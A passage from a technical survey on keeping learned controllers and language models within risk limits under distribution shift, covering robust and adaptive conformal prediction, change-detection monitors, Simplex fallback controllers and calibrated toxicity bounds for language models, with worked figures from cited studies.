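A developer who can't estimate the ratio may still be willing to assume a limit on the size of the change. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) choose a margin wide enough for every distribution within a stated distance of P. They prove that this margin is a higher quantile of the recorded scores, and that the quantile's level depends on the distance and ε but not on the shape of P.

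For total variation, the developer calibrates for the perturbed risk level, ε − d, instead of ε. The margin is the k-th smallest of N scores, where

k = (N + 1)(1 − ε + d), rounded up.

With 1,000 recordings and ε = 0.05, the results are:

| Allowed distance d | Score used as the margin |
|---|---|
| 0 | 951st |
| 0.02 | 971st |
| 0.04 | 991st |
| 0.049 | 1,000th (the largest) |
| 0.05 or more | infinite |

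More recordings do not change the last row. If d is at least ε, then for any finite margin, some distribution within the allowed distance gives probability ε to outcomes worse than that margin. No method can rule this out from P and d alone. For a limit of 0.001, the developer would have to know that the total variation distance is below 0.001.

The theory in *Robust Validation* excludes total variation and covers distances that penalize very large likelihood ratios more heavily. One example is the chi-squared distance, the average under P of (likelihood ratio − 1)². If it is at most 0.1, an event with probability p under P has a probability of at most

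p + √(0.1 × p(1 − p))

under Q. The margin is then finite for any ε, given enough data. But at ε = 0.001 the developer must calibrate for a miss rate of about 0.00001, which takes about 102,000 recordings instead of 999.

The guarantee holds for the next case with probability at least 1 − ε for every Q within the radius. If the true distance is larger than the developer assumed, the guarantee weakens gradually. For total variation, the miss rate exceeds ε by at most the difference between the true and assumed distances.

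In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) applied the total variation version to a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 60 feet. The standard deviation of the altitude noise was 3 feet in the calibration data and 3.5 feet in the test data. They permitted a miss rate of 20 percent and allowed for a total variation distance of 0.142, which raises the margin from the 1,601st to the 1,885th smallest of 2,000 scores. In 50 repetitions, this direct method reached the 80 percent target only with the allowance. Two other, more cautious methods, which bound each safety requirement separately, reached it without the allowance. With a permitted miss rate of 10 percent, the same allowance would have made every margin infinite, even though the noise had grown by only a sixth.

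The radius is again the weak point. In a second test, on a simulated robot arm, Zhao and colleagues used 800 trajectories from each distribution to estimate the distance between them, but a developer with 800 trajectories from Q could calibrate on them directly. Cauchois and colleagues propose choosing the radius from the calibration data alone. They look for groups of similar cases with unusually high scores and pick a radius large enough to cover them. This protects against today's difficult cases becoming more common in the future, but they describe the choice as a heuristic.

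### Adjusting the margin after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, make no assumption about the distance between P and Q. Their algorithm replaces ε with a working miss rate α, which changes after every case:

new α = old α + γ(ε − miss).

Here "miss" is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. The next margin is the 1 − α quantile of the scores in a calibration set, which the developer can keep updating with recent cases. A miss lowers α, which widens the margin, and a correct forecast raises α, which narrows it. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers α by 0.0045 and a correct forecast raises it by 0.0005. If α starts at 0.1, it falls below zero after 23 misses in a row, and the margin becomes infinite.

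The proof of the guarantee adds up the updates. After T cases,

α = starting α + γ(εT − number of misses).

A negative α makes the margin infinite, and an infinite margin can't miss, so α rises again. It therefore never falls below −γ, which means that

number of misses ≤ εT + (starting α + γ)/γ.

The last term is 21 in this example, so 1,000 cases contain at most 121 misses and 10,000 contain at most 1,021. This holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary chooses.

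Gibbs and Candès tested the algorithm on forecasts of stock market volatility. A fixed rule clearly failed for four of the 12 stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive rule kept coverage close to the 90 percent target for all 12. They measured coverage over windows of about two years, each of which allows around 50 misses, so the coverage figures don't show whether the misses were spread out or came in the same few weeks.

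### The long-run share and the next case

The adaptive guarantee limits the share of misses over a long period, while the weighted and robust guarantees limit the probability that the next case is a miss. These can differ greatly. For example, a rule that ignored the data and repeatedly gave an infinite margin nine times, then no margin the tenth time, would have a long-run miss rate of at most 10 percent, even though anyone who knew the rule would know which cases were dangerous. Gibbs and Candès also show that their algorithm has approximately the right coverage at most times, but this result assumes that the distribution changes little and that the forecasting method has a certain simple form.

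The algorithm also can't widen the margin for a new danger until an outcome has exceeded the current one. And because α can't rise far above 1 either, the share of misses approaches exactly ε. If the forecasts are so good that misses are rare, the algorithm narrows the margin until misses become more frequent. A developer can prevent this by never letting α rise above ε. The upper limit on misses still holds, since the cap can only lower α, but the algorithm still responds to a new danger only after a miss.

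At a strict limit such as ε = 0.001, with the same step size, one miss makes α negative, and the margin stays infinite for about the next 800 cases. The car would have to wait for about 800 pedestrians before it could plan a normal route again. A step size of 0.0001 makes the response gentler, but the bound then permits 11 misses more than εT instead of about one more.

These properties suit a forecaster who makes many predictions, soon learns the outcomes and loses little from a miss. If an interval for tomorrow's volatility is too narrow, the forecaster can widen the next one, and later good intervals make up for the error. When a miss can kill someone, later successes don't compensate for it, and the system may not get another case to learn from.

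One partial answer from work on planning is that a miss usually comes before any harm. A pedestrian who steps out of the predicted tube is still some distance from the car, and a planner that runs several times per second can respond. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) saw simulated collisions only when other vehicles went far outside their predicted regions. Replanning at every step reduced collisions even when the regions failed more often than intended. The adaptive algorithm can then learn from harmless misses, though its guarantee does not cover how many will be harmless. Rahaman and colleagues reject adaptive methods for their purpose because an average over time does not ensure safety at each moment.

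Another approach is to count errors per run instead of per moment. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches recorded or simulated runs of a robot and stops each one when it becomes unsafe. The method keeps only the final state of each stopped run, and during use it raises an alarm when the robot comes close to one of these states. The alarm misses at most a share ε of unsafe runs. Feldman and colleagues call the guarantees of time-series methods somewhat weaker than this one. But their guarantee also requires exchangeable data, and they advise choosing starting states that match those expected in deployment. With 25 unsafe examples, the method cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1/26, or about 4 percent.

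### Conformal decision theory

An infinite margin is easy to write down, but a robot has to act. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, therefore adjust the decision directly, without a margin. A number λ sets how boldly the agent acts, and after each step

new λ = old λ + γ(ε − loss),

where the loss lies between 0 and 1. High losses thus make the agent more cautious. Since only the losses from the agent's own decisions matter, a pedestrian on the far side of the square has no effect, however unpredictable that person is.

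In place of an infinite margin, the theory assumes that the agent is "eventually safe". This means that a safe level of caution exists and that, if the agent stays at or below this λ for K steps, its average loss over those steps is at most ε, whatever the rest of the world does. K allows for the time that a robot needs to slow down or turn away. The average loss after t steps is then at most

ε + ((starting λ − safe λ)/γ + K)/t.

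Suppose each collision counts as a loss of 1, the robot starts at the safe level and K is 20. The bound then permits 20 collisions in addition to the share ε. If the robot instead starts one unit above the safe level and γ is 0.05, the bound permits 40. These are upper limits, and a good planner would have far fewer collisions, but they show how weakly the guarantee constrains the first collision.

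Lekeufack and colleagues acknowledge that a safe decision may not exist, and that showing one does requires knowledge of the application. On a road with a fast car behind and a pedestrian in front, there may be no level of caution that is safe against everything the others could do. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors, Conformal Decision Policies* (2024), which applies the theory to groups of robots, also requires each agent to learn afterwards what the others actually did.

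The main experiment used drone recordings of pedestrians. A simulated robot had to cross a busy area while keeping an average distance of at least two metres from the nearest person. It reached its goal faster than a planner with adaptive conformal inference at every step size tested. It avoided collisions when the step size was large enough, but hit people when the step size was close to zero. A limit on average distance permits contact at one moment if the robot is four metres away at another. The recorded pedestrians could not react to the robot, so the experiment doesn't test how people would respond to it.

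### Conformal control of CVaR

The methods so far limit how often a miss occurs or how large the average loss is. *Conformal Risk Training* (Yeh, Christianson et al., 2025) extends conformal calibration to CVaR. Its agent also has a setting λ that makes decisions bolder, and the developer looks for the boldest setting that keeps CVaR within a limit ℓ.

The method uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula with a threshold z that the developer fixes in advance. For each setting, the developer takes the N recorded losses and adds one imaginary loss equal to the highest possible value, B. The setting is acceptable if

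z + (sum of max(loss − z, 0) over all N + 1 losses)/(β(N + 1)) ≤ ℓ.

The imaginary loss stands for the new case, whose loss is still unknown. With B = 100, ℓ = 10, β = 0.05 and z = 5, it adds 95 to the sum, so no setting can pass with fewer than 379 recordings, even if none of them has a loss above 5. If the limit of 10 applied to the average loss instead, nine recordings with zero loss would be enough. With 1,000 recordings, the recorded losses may exceed 5 by a total of about 155, which allows ten losses of 20 but not eleven.

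The result is a bound on the CVaR of the next loss. Like the basic conformal rule, it averages over possible calibration sets and has no separate confidence error. It has several conditions:

- The recorded losses and the new one must be exchangeable.
- Each loss must be monotone in λ, meaning that it only rises or only falls as the agent becomes bolder. A trading position satisfies this, because doubling the position doubles the gain or loss. Driving may not, since a car that brakes harder for a pedestrian becomes more likely to be hit from behind.
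- The developer must know B and must choose z without looking at the calibration losses.

The exchangeability assumption rules out a change of distribution, but a CVaR bound still limits the mean loss under any distribution Q whose likelihood ratio to the calibration distribution is at most 1/β. To limit CVaR itself when the ratio is at most M, the developer can calibrate at a tail fraction of β/M. This requires more data because the imaginary loss counts M times as much.

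Yeh and colleagues tested the method on a battery used to buy and sell electricity. A neural network forecasts the next day's prices, an optimizer plans when to charge and discharge, and λ scales the whole plan between zero and full size. The table shows the CVaR of the trading loss, averaged over ten trained models.

| CVaR limit | Measured, worst 10% | Measured, worst 5% | Measured, worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
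| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 8.1 | 6.6 |

The averages are 19 to 35 percent below the limits, and this unused margin is one drawback of the guarantee. The researchers recovered some profit by including the calibration step when training the forecaster. Profit was then 7.2 to 22.6 percent higher than when they calibrated a finished forecaster, and CVaR stayed within its limit.

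Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to deployment. The researchers set the ceiling B at 100λ because no loss in their training and validation data was higher. An unprecedented price spike could push losses above that ceiling and invalidate the guarantee. They also split the validation and test data at random. As Cauchois and colleagues point out, a random split makes data exchangeable by construction, so this test can't show how well the bound would hold in a later year with different prices.

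### Generating calibration data for a new environment

Rahaman and colleagues try to avoid using old calibration data. They assume that the environment changes with a quantity the agent can observe, such as traffic density or visibility. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic samples, learns how the size of the forecast errors depends on that quantity. In deployment, the agent briefly measures the quantity, generates several hundred errors for the current conditions, and takes their quantile. It then adds a margin r for the difference between generated and real errors, and plans a route outside the resulting regions.

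If no error needs to move by more than r to turn the generated distribution into the real one, and the planner always finds a route, the whole run is safe with probability at least 1 − ε. Generating more errors makes the quantile more precise but doesn't reduce r, which depends on the generator's accuracy. The method also can't detect changes that don't affect the observed quantity, such as drivers becoming less attentive while traffic density stays the same.

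The experiment took place in a simulated corridor with two lanes, where the agent had to avoid two other vehicles. The researchers created ten environments by making the vehicles slightly faster and moving their destinations sideways in equal steps. They trained the generator on every second environment and tested on all ten, with a target of 90 percent. Four of the five unseen environments therefore lay between two that the generator knew. They compared four ways to set the regions:

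| Calibration data | Margin r | Result when the agent plans only once |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded in one fixed environment | None | Frequent collisions |
| Generated for the current environment | None | Some collisions |
| Generated for the current environment | Estimated from test data | Almost no collisions, 90% target met |
| Generated for the current environment | Calculated from a theoretical bound | Almost no collisions, 90% target met |

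Both versions with a margin kept this record in all ten environments, and also when the agent replanned at every step. Generated data alone were not enough, even though the generator matched each environment best when given the correct value of the observed quantity.

Planning took about 42 milliseconds per step without the generator and less than half a second with 500 to 1,000 generated errors. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use. But half a second is four of the simulator's time steps, so a car that took that long to plan would have to act on an outdated plan.

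The calculated margin is not fully justified, because the bound limits the root-mean-square distance between the generated and real errors, whereas the guarantee requires a limit on the largest distance. If 1 percent of errors are one metre larger than the generator predicts and the rest are correct, the root-mean-square distance is only 0.1 metres, but a margin of 0.1 metres would not cover the larger errors. The developer could fix this by using both a wider margin and a higher quantile. With a root-mean-square distance of 0.1 metres, at most 4 percent of errors can differ by more than 0.5 metres, so a margin of 0.5 metres is valid if the developer also lowers the permitted miss rate used for calibration by 4 percentage points.

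The estimated margin avoids this problem but requires data from the new environment. When there are none, the researchers pool data from the most similar known environments, which assumes that the new one resembles them. They state that r cannot be known without prior knowledge. They leave vehicles that react to the agent's plans and environments that change during a run to future work.

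## Monitoring during operation and falling back

A developer can also monitor the agent while it works and hand control to a simpler system when something goes wrong. The monitor can track failures, the agent's inputs and prediction errors, or a forecast of how the current run will end. This choice largely determines how much harm occurs before the monitor raises an alarm.

### Counting failures

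Suppose a policy's failure rate rises from 0.001 to 0.01 per run. A sequential test can detect this with the same kind of bet that Dejavu uses before an update. The gambler again starts with one unit of money. Each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.001 = 10, and each safe run multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. The monitor raises an alarm if the money reaches 100 units. If the failure rate is still 0.001, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 percent.

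If the rate has risen to 0.01, the logarithm of the money grows on average by

0.01 × ln 10 + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) = 0.0141

per run. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two failure rates, and it measures how much evidence an average run provides. The alarm requires a logarithm of ln 100 = 4.61, which takes about

4.61/0.0141 ≈ 330 runs.

About three of those runs fail. Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove that no test with the same false-alarm level has a shorter average delay. The betting test itself takes somewhat longer, because the failure that triggers the alarm usually carries the money well past 100. The same formula gives these minimum delays for other changes from a rate of 0.001:

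| New failure rate | Average runs before an alarm | Average failures in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 11,900 | 24 |
| 0.005 | 1,140 | 5.7 |
| 0.01 | 330 | 3.3 |
| 0.1 | 13 | 1.3 |

A robot that makes one run a day would need 11 months to complete 330 runs. A fleet of 330 robots could complete them in a day, if the change affects every robot equally, but about three runs would still fail.

These figures assume that the test starts when the rate rises. After 1,000 runs at the old rate, the gambler has typically lost almost everything and would need about 480 more runs to recover. The usual remedy, CUSUM, tops the money up to one unit whenever it falls below that. With endless fresh money, a false alarm will happen eventually, so the developer limits how often false alarms occur instead of the chance of ever having one. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues,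 2021) gives the shortest possible delay under such a limit as roughly the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, divided by the same divergence. For one false alarm per 100,000 runs, this is about 820 runs, eight of which fail.

Their survey illustrates the trade-off with a signal whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at the 500th observation. With an alarm threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the change 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner, but it produced a false alarm at observation 112.

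Monitoring the cost of each run can reveal a change much faster than counting violations, because runs without violations also provide evidence. In the earlier example, the mean of normally distributed costs rises by one standard deviation, and violations increase from 0.1 to 1.8 percent of runs. A test that counts violations needs at least 128 runs on average to detect this change, while a test that uses the costs could need as few as nine. This advantage disappears if the change affects only rare runs.

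A CVaR limit requires the costs in any case, because a failure count can't distinguish policy A from policy B in the earlier table.

### Test martingales

A monitor can also check whether new data still resemble the calibration data, without waiting for a failure. One way is to use a conformal test martingale, which is built from bets against exchangeability. For each new case, the monitor computes a score, such as the error in a forecast stopping distance or a measure of how unusual a camera image is. It then calculates a p-value, the share of all scores so far that are at least as high as the new one, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the earlier p-values were.

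The gambler's money is multiplied by

1 + b(p − 0.5),

where b is −1 for a bet on unusually high scores, 1 for a bet on unusually low ones and 0 for no bet. With b = −1, a p-value of 0.02 multiplies the money by 1.48 and a p-value of 0.98 multiplies it by 0.52. The average multiplier is 1 if the data are exchangeable, so an alarm at 100 units again has at most a 1 percent chance of ever being false.

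An alarm takes at least 12 cases, because each case multiplies the money by at most 1.5, even if every new score is higher than all earlier ones. This monitor can take a policy out of service after a change, but it is too slow to stop a robot that is about to hit a shelf.

### WATCH

An exchangeability test responds to harmless changes as well as harmful ones. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate the two. Its example is a model that predicts a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An increase in young adults, whose risk is low and easy to predict, needs no alarm. A shift towards patients much older than those the model has seen may be harmful. A new microbe that causes especially severe infections in children may also be harmful, even if the patients' ages stay the same.

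The method runs two martingales side by side. One monitors only the inputs, and the other monitors prediction errors. When the input monitor crosses a threshold, the method starts to reweight the calibration data to match the new inputs, using likelihood ratios that a classifier estimates as data arrive. The two monitors then have four possible combinations:

| Input monitor | Error monitor | Interpretation |
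|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Quiet | No change detected |
| High | Quiet | Mild change, corrected by reweighting |
| High | Alarm | Inputs too different for reweighting to work |
| Quiet | Alarm | Same inputs, but different outcomes |

In a test on medical spending data, the researchers changed the mix of people after 500 of 3,000 cases. The prediction intervals still covered at least 90 percent of outcomes, as intended. An ordinary martingale raised an alarm anyway, while WATCH adapted and produced narrower intervals. In a test on photographs with altered brightness, WATCH raised no alarm under mild and moderate changes but did under the most severe one.

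The researchers also measured how many cases each method needed to detect a harmful change in outcomes. They compared WATCH with methods that track how often the prediction interval misses.

| Data | WATCH, at most 1% chance of any false alarm | Tracking misses, same limit | WATCH, one false alarm per 20,000 cases | Tracking misses, same limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
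| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was more than three times as fast as the other method under the stricter false-alarm limit. Its advantage was much smaller when occasional false alarms were acceptable, and on the bicycle data the two methods were equally fast.

WATCH needs p-values that are independent of one another, but early versions of the paper omitted a condition required for this. Each new case may depend on which values came before, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues found the error during a review with the AI model Claude Opus 5, and they give a counterexample with three observations. They state that the condition holds in the setting WATCH uses, where cases are independent, so the experiments remain valid. For a robot, however, the condition rules out treating successive moments of a run as separate cases,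 because each position depends on the one before it. A whole run can count as one case, but this makes detection slower.

### False alarms and undetected changes

WATCH measures harm by prediction errors, but a policy can become dangerous while predictions remain good. Suppose the delivery robot that fails only on ice correctly predicts its stopping distance there. When icy starts become more common, the input monitor detects the change and the method reweights the data. If the weights are right, the error monitor raises no alarm, even though the robot now fails far more often. A developer who uses WATCH with a policy should therefore also check how an input change affects the policy's risk.

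A monitor can't detect a change that leaves the distribution of its signals the same. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the signal distributions before and after the change is then zero, so the minimum detection delay is infinite. For example, worn wheels don't alter camera images, so a monitor would need to check another signal, such as stopping distances, to detect them.

False alarms add up across a fleet. If 1,000 robots each have a monitor with a 1 percent lifetime chance of a false alarm, the fleet can expect up to ten. To keep that expected number at 0.01, the developer can raise each monitor's threshold from 100 to 100,000. Detection then takes about 2.5 times as long, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the threshold. People can easily ignore alarms they expect to be false, which is a reason to accept some of that delay.

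### Forecasting the rest of a run

Predictive runtime verification checks the run in progress. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a formal specification of what the agent must do, which gives every trajectory a robustness score. A positive score means the trajectory meets the specification, and a higher score means it does so by a wider margin. For example, if an aircraft must stay above 60 feet, the score is its lowest altitude minus 60.

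The monitor works as follows:

1. Part of the way through a run, a neural network forecasts the remaining states.
2. The monitor calculates the robustness score of the forecast trajectory.
3. It subtracts a margin for forecasts that are too optimistic. The margin is a quantile of the difference between forecast and true scores in simulated runs, raised to allow for a stated distance d between the simulator and deployment.
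4. If the result is positive, the monitor accepts the run. Otherwise it raises an alarm.

If the true distance is at most d, then with probability 1 − ε the run's real score is at least the calculated lower bound. This holds for a single check made at a time chosen in advance. If the monitor repeats the check throughout the run, the chance that at least one bound is wrong can exceed ε.

The main experiment used simulated drones flying among 14 obstacles. Their reference speed was 6 in the calibration runs and 5.9 in the test runs. The monitor observed the first 50 time steps and forecast up to step 120. In one task, a single drone had to reach a goal while avoiding the ground and the obstacles. In another, it also had to stay in contact with a ground observer through other drones.

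| Task | Estimated distance d | Score used as the margin (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Single drone in a swarm of 5 | 0.172 | 487th |
| With communication, 5 drones | 0.140 | 471st |
| With communication, 7 drones | 0.077 | 440th |
| With communication, 10 drones | 0.145 | 474th |

With a permitted miss rate of 20 percent, the ordinary rule would use the 401st score. In 50 repetitions of the five-drone communication task, the rule with the allowance reached 80 percent coverage but the ordinary rule did not. A separate trial compared three types of forecasting network on 100 test runs, with a 70 percent target and an allowance of 0.217. Coverage was 78, 69 and 87 percent, and the one-point shortfall is small enough to be due to chance. The least accurate network had the highest coverage because its margin was so wide, which also made its bounds less informative.

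Another version calculates a bound for each part of the specification, so an engineer can see which requirement is at risk and when. It covered every run in the network comparison. But the variant that works from regions around the forecast positions took 3.1 seconds per run with five drones and 7.8 seconds with ten, excluding the forecast, while the direct method took less than 0.1 seconds.

Zhao and colleagues had earlier tested the approach on a Franka robot arm, also in simulation. The arm had to carry a small box past a human inspector without exceeding a speed limit, then put it down at a target. The box started at a random point in a square 20 centimetres wide, and the researchers moved that square by 1 centimetre in each direction for the test. The estimated distance was 0.051 for the direct method and 0.076 for the more detailed one. With 1,500 calibration runs, the detailed method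 exceeded its 80 percent target. The researchers left out runs in which the arm failed to place the box, so the test doesn't show how the monitor handles those failures.

### How the researchers estimated the distance

In both studies, the researchers ran the calibration and test simulators and computed the forecast errors in each. They smoothed the errors from each simulator into a density curve and took half the area between the two curves as the total variation distance. They did this for three kinds of error and used the largest distance. Comparing errors is easier than comparing whole trajectories, and it is sufficient because the guarantee depends only on the distribution of the errors.

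However, the estimate has no confidence bound. For the drones, Zhao and colleagues used all 500 test runs to set d, then drew their test samples from the same 500. The experiments therefore show that the margin works when d is about right, but not that a developer could find d before deployment. The researchers say they estimated d for validation and that users can treat it as a tuning parameter.

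Sometimes a developer can instead calculate the distance without test runs. The two squares of starting positions for the box overlap by 90.25 percent, so their total variation distance is 0.0975. If nothing else differs, the distributions of trajectories can't be further apart than that, although leaving out failed runs could change the figure slightly. To use this method, the developer must know that the box will move and that everything else will stay the same.

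Rare failures are harder to monitor. With ε = 0.2, the monitor may wrongly accept up to 20 percent of all runs. If the policy fails in only one run in 1,000, a monitor that accepted every run would wrongly accept just 0.1 percent. A useful monitor for such a policy needs an ε well below 0.001, and the margin is finite only if d is smaller than ε. In the drone experiments, a speed change of less than 2 percent gave distances of 0.077 to 0.172.

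### The Simplex arrangement

An alarm only helps if the system has a safer action to take. The Simplex arrangement combines a learned or otherwise complex controller, a simple backup controller that engineers can verify, and a rule for switching between them. Crenshaw (2008) traces the arrangement to a 2001 paper by Lui Sha.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a rescue by a system of this type in May 2016. A student pilot lost consciousness in a tight turn, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The aircraft's automatic system predicted a collision with the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above it.

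The main controller there was a person, but the system works the same way with a neural network, because the backup's proof doesn't depend on how the main controller chooses its actions. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore don't need to repeat the proof after each update to the main controller. This is a major advantage over a certificate that covers only one policy.

### When switching is too late

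The switching rule must act while the backup can still prevent harm. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car traveling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no brake can stop it in time. The rule therefore needs the set of recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely.

It must also allow for what happens before its next check. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method, which shrinks the recoverable set by the fastest possible change in state multiplied by the time between checks. For a robot approaching a shelf at speed v, with acceleration of at most a, braking of b and τ seconds between checks, the last safe distance for switching is

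vτ + aτ²/2 + (v + aτ)²/(2b).

The first two terms give the distance the robot can travel before the next check, and the last is its stopping distance from the speed it may have reached by then. Suppose the warehouse robot is moving at 2 metres per second on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.50, which allows braking of 4.9 metres per second squared. If it checks every 0.1 seconds and can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared, it must switch to braking about 70 centimetres from the shelf. A rule that used only its current stopping distance of 41 centimetres would trigger braking too late.

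Slow monitors make this worse. If a forecast takes half a second, the robot travels at least another metre in the meantime.

Switching to a backup controller too early wastes the main controller's ability. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address this with several backup controllers. They calculate in advance the states from which each backup can recover under different conditions, then combine the results during operation. This method kept a learned path-following controller safe in simulation and on a physical robot. The switching decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, less than 10 percent of the time between control commands.

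The system also has to decide when to switch back. Switching too quickly between two stable controllers can make the system unstable. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore keeps the backup in control for a minimum period, called the dwell time.

### Where the backup itself works

A backup still relies on assumptions about deployment. Hobbs and colleagues state that a model-based safety guarantee is invalid when the real system deviates significantly from the model. On a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.45, the warehouse robot that switches at 70 centimetres can still hit the shelf at about 0.7 metres per second. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, it would have to switch about 2.7 metres away. Engineers can design for ice, but the robot will then brake early on dry floors too, unless it can reliably distinguish them from ice.

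The same caution applies to a shield that relies on forecasts, such as the diabetes shield, whose model was tested only in the simulator that supplied its training data. Developers should check whether the validation of any such component covered the states in which it will take over. Those states are unusual by design, because the main controller has just led the system into them.

A change in conditions can also make takeovers both more frequent and less successful. Suppose the backup takes over in 1 percent of runs and fails in 5 percent of those, for an overall failure rate of 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. In icy weather, it may take over in 20 percent of runs and fail in 20 percent of those, which raises the failure rate to 0.04, or 80 times the original.

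The controllers may also share parts that can fail. If fog makes a sensor overestimate the distance to the shelf, the learned controller and the switching rule both receive the wrong value. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the operating system crashes and stops the backup or the switching rule, the guarantee no longer holds.

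In some applications, no action is safe in all conditions. A warehouse robot can usually stop, but an aircraft can't stop in the air, and a patient with type 1 diabetes can't go without insulin for long.

Takeovers can at least serve as an early warning. In the icy-weather example, a test that counts takeovers needs at least 11 runs on average to detect the rise in the takeover rate from 1 to 20 percent, with a false-alarm level of 1 percent. About 0.4 failures are expected in those runs. A test that counts only failures needs at least 34 runs, with 1.3 failures expected.

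## Language models and bounds calibrated on a set of prompts

A language model can write harmful text in a small share of its responses, so its developer may also want a chance constraint or a CVaR limit. The terms translate as follows:

| Term | Meaning for a language model |
|---|---|
| Policy | The model, with its standing instructions and sampling settings |
| Starting state | The user's prompt |
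| Trajectory | The prompt and the response |
| Cost (C) | A harm score for the response, such as its toxicity from 0 to 1 |
| Reference distribution (P) | The prompts and scored responses that a given prompt collection and scorer produce for that policy |

If 2,995 prompts drawn at random from a collection produce no response with a toxicity above 0.5, the developer can certify with 95 percent confidence a violation rate of at most 0.001 for further prompts from that collection. A single exchange has no physical surroundings that could change, so the choice of prompts matters even more than the choice of starting states does for a robot. In a longer conversation, the user's next message also depends on the model's last reply.

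### Training with a limit on average harm

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's comparisons of its responses. A separate reward model learns to predict which of two responses people prefer, and the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. A single reward combines helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict, since a refusal is harmless but often unhelpful.

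In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and label a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers used the harmlessness data to train a cost model, which gives harmful responses a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. They wanted every response to have a cost of at most zero, but that is hard to achieve with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead.

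Three rounds of this training reduced the share of harmful responses by Alpaca-7B, a small open model, from 53.08 to 2.45 percent. From the second round on, the team searched for prompts that still caused failures and added them to the training data, keeping a tenth for the evaluation. The 2.45 percent therefore reflects the kinds of failures the team had found.

Any limit on average cost allows harmless responses to offset harmful ones. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) therefore constrains the whole cost distribution by requiring that, at every cost level, the share of responses above that level be no larger than for a reference model. This also keeps VaR and CVaR at or below the reference model's values, but that is useful only if the reference model is safe enough.

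In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) keep the limit on average cost but add a test before release. They hold out some prompts, train on the rest with a stricter limit, and then have the trained model answer the held-out prompts. They release the model only if an upper confidence bound on its average cost is within the limit. The design follows high-confidence policy improvement but needs no importance weights, because the new model can answer test prompts without harming anyone.

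In 30 trials with a permitted error rate of 10 percent, the method never returned an unsafe model. If the trials were independent, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its error rate would be 9.5 percent, but they resampled the same data and so were not fully independent. Every candidate passed the test, so the trials don't show whether the test would have stopped an unsafe one. The guarantee assumes that prompts in deployment have the same distribution as those in training. Chittepu and colleagues warn that harmful prompts may become more common and that users may rephrase them to avoid detection.

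### A CVaR limit on toxic responses

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, leave the language model unchanged and calibrate a filter:

1. The model writes several responses to each prompt in the calibration set.
2. An automatic scorer and human raters each score the toxicity of every response.
3. For a given threshold λ, the filter keeps the responses whose automatic score is below λ. The prompt's loss is the worst human score among them, or zero if the filter keeps none.
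4. The developer estimates the CVaR of these losses, adds a margin for sampling error, and picks the highest λ at which the total is within the limit and has been for every lower λ.

The loss is that of the worst response kept, so the bound holds whichever kept response the system shows. In use, the model writes responses until one passes the filter, which takes ten attempts on average if one in ten passes for a prompt.

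At 95 percent confidence, the margin in step 4 is

1.645 × s/(β√n),

where β is the tail fraction, n is the number of prompts, and s is the standard deviation of the losses after raising all those below the VaR to the VaR. (The paper's β is one minus the tail fraction.) With s = 0.05, n = 6,000 and β = 0.1, the margin is about 0.01. The formula is exact only in the limit of many prompts.

The researchers ran Llama 2 7B on 10,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of text openings that can lead to toxic continuations. They calibrated on 60 percent of the prompts and tested on the rest, with tail fractions of 50, 25 and 10 percent and CVaR limits from 0.15 to 0.35. The measured CVaR stayed within the limit and was closer to it than under two more cautious methods, so the model needed fewer attempts per prompt.

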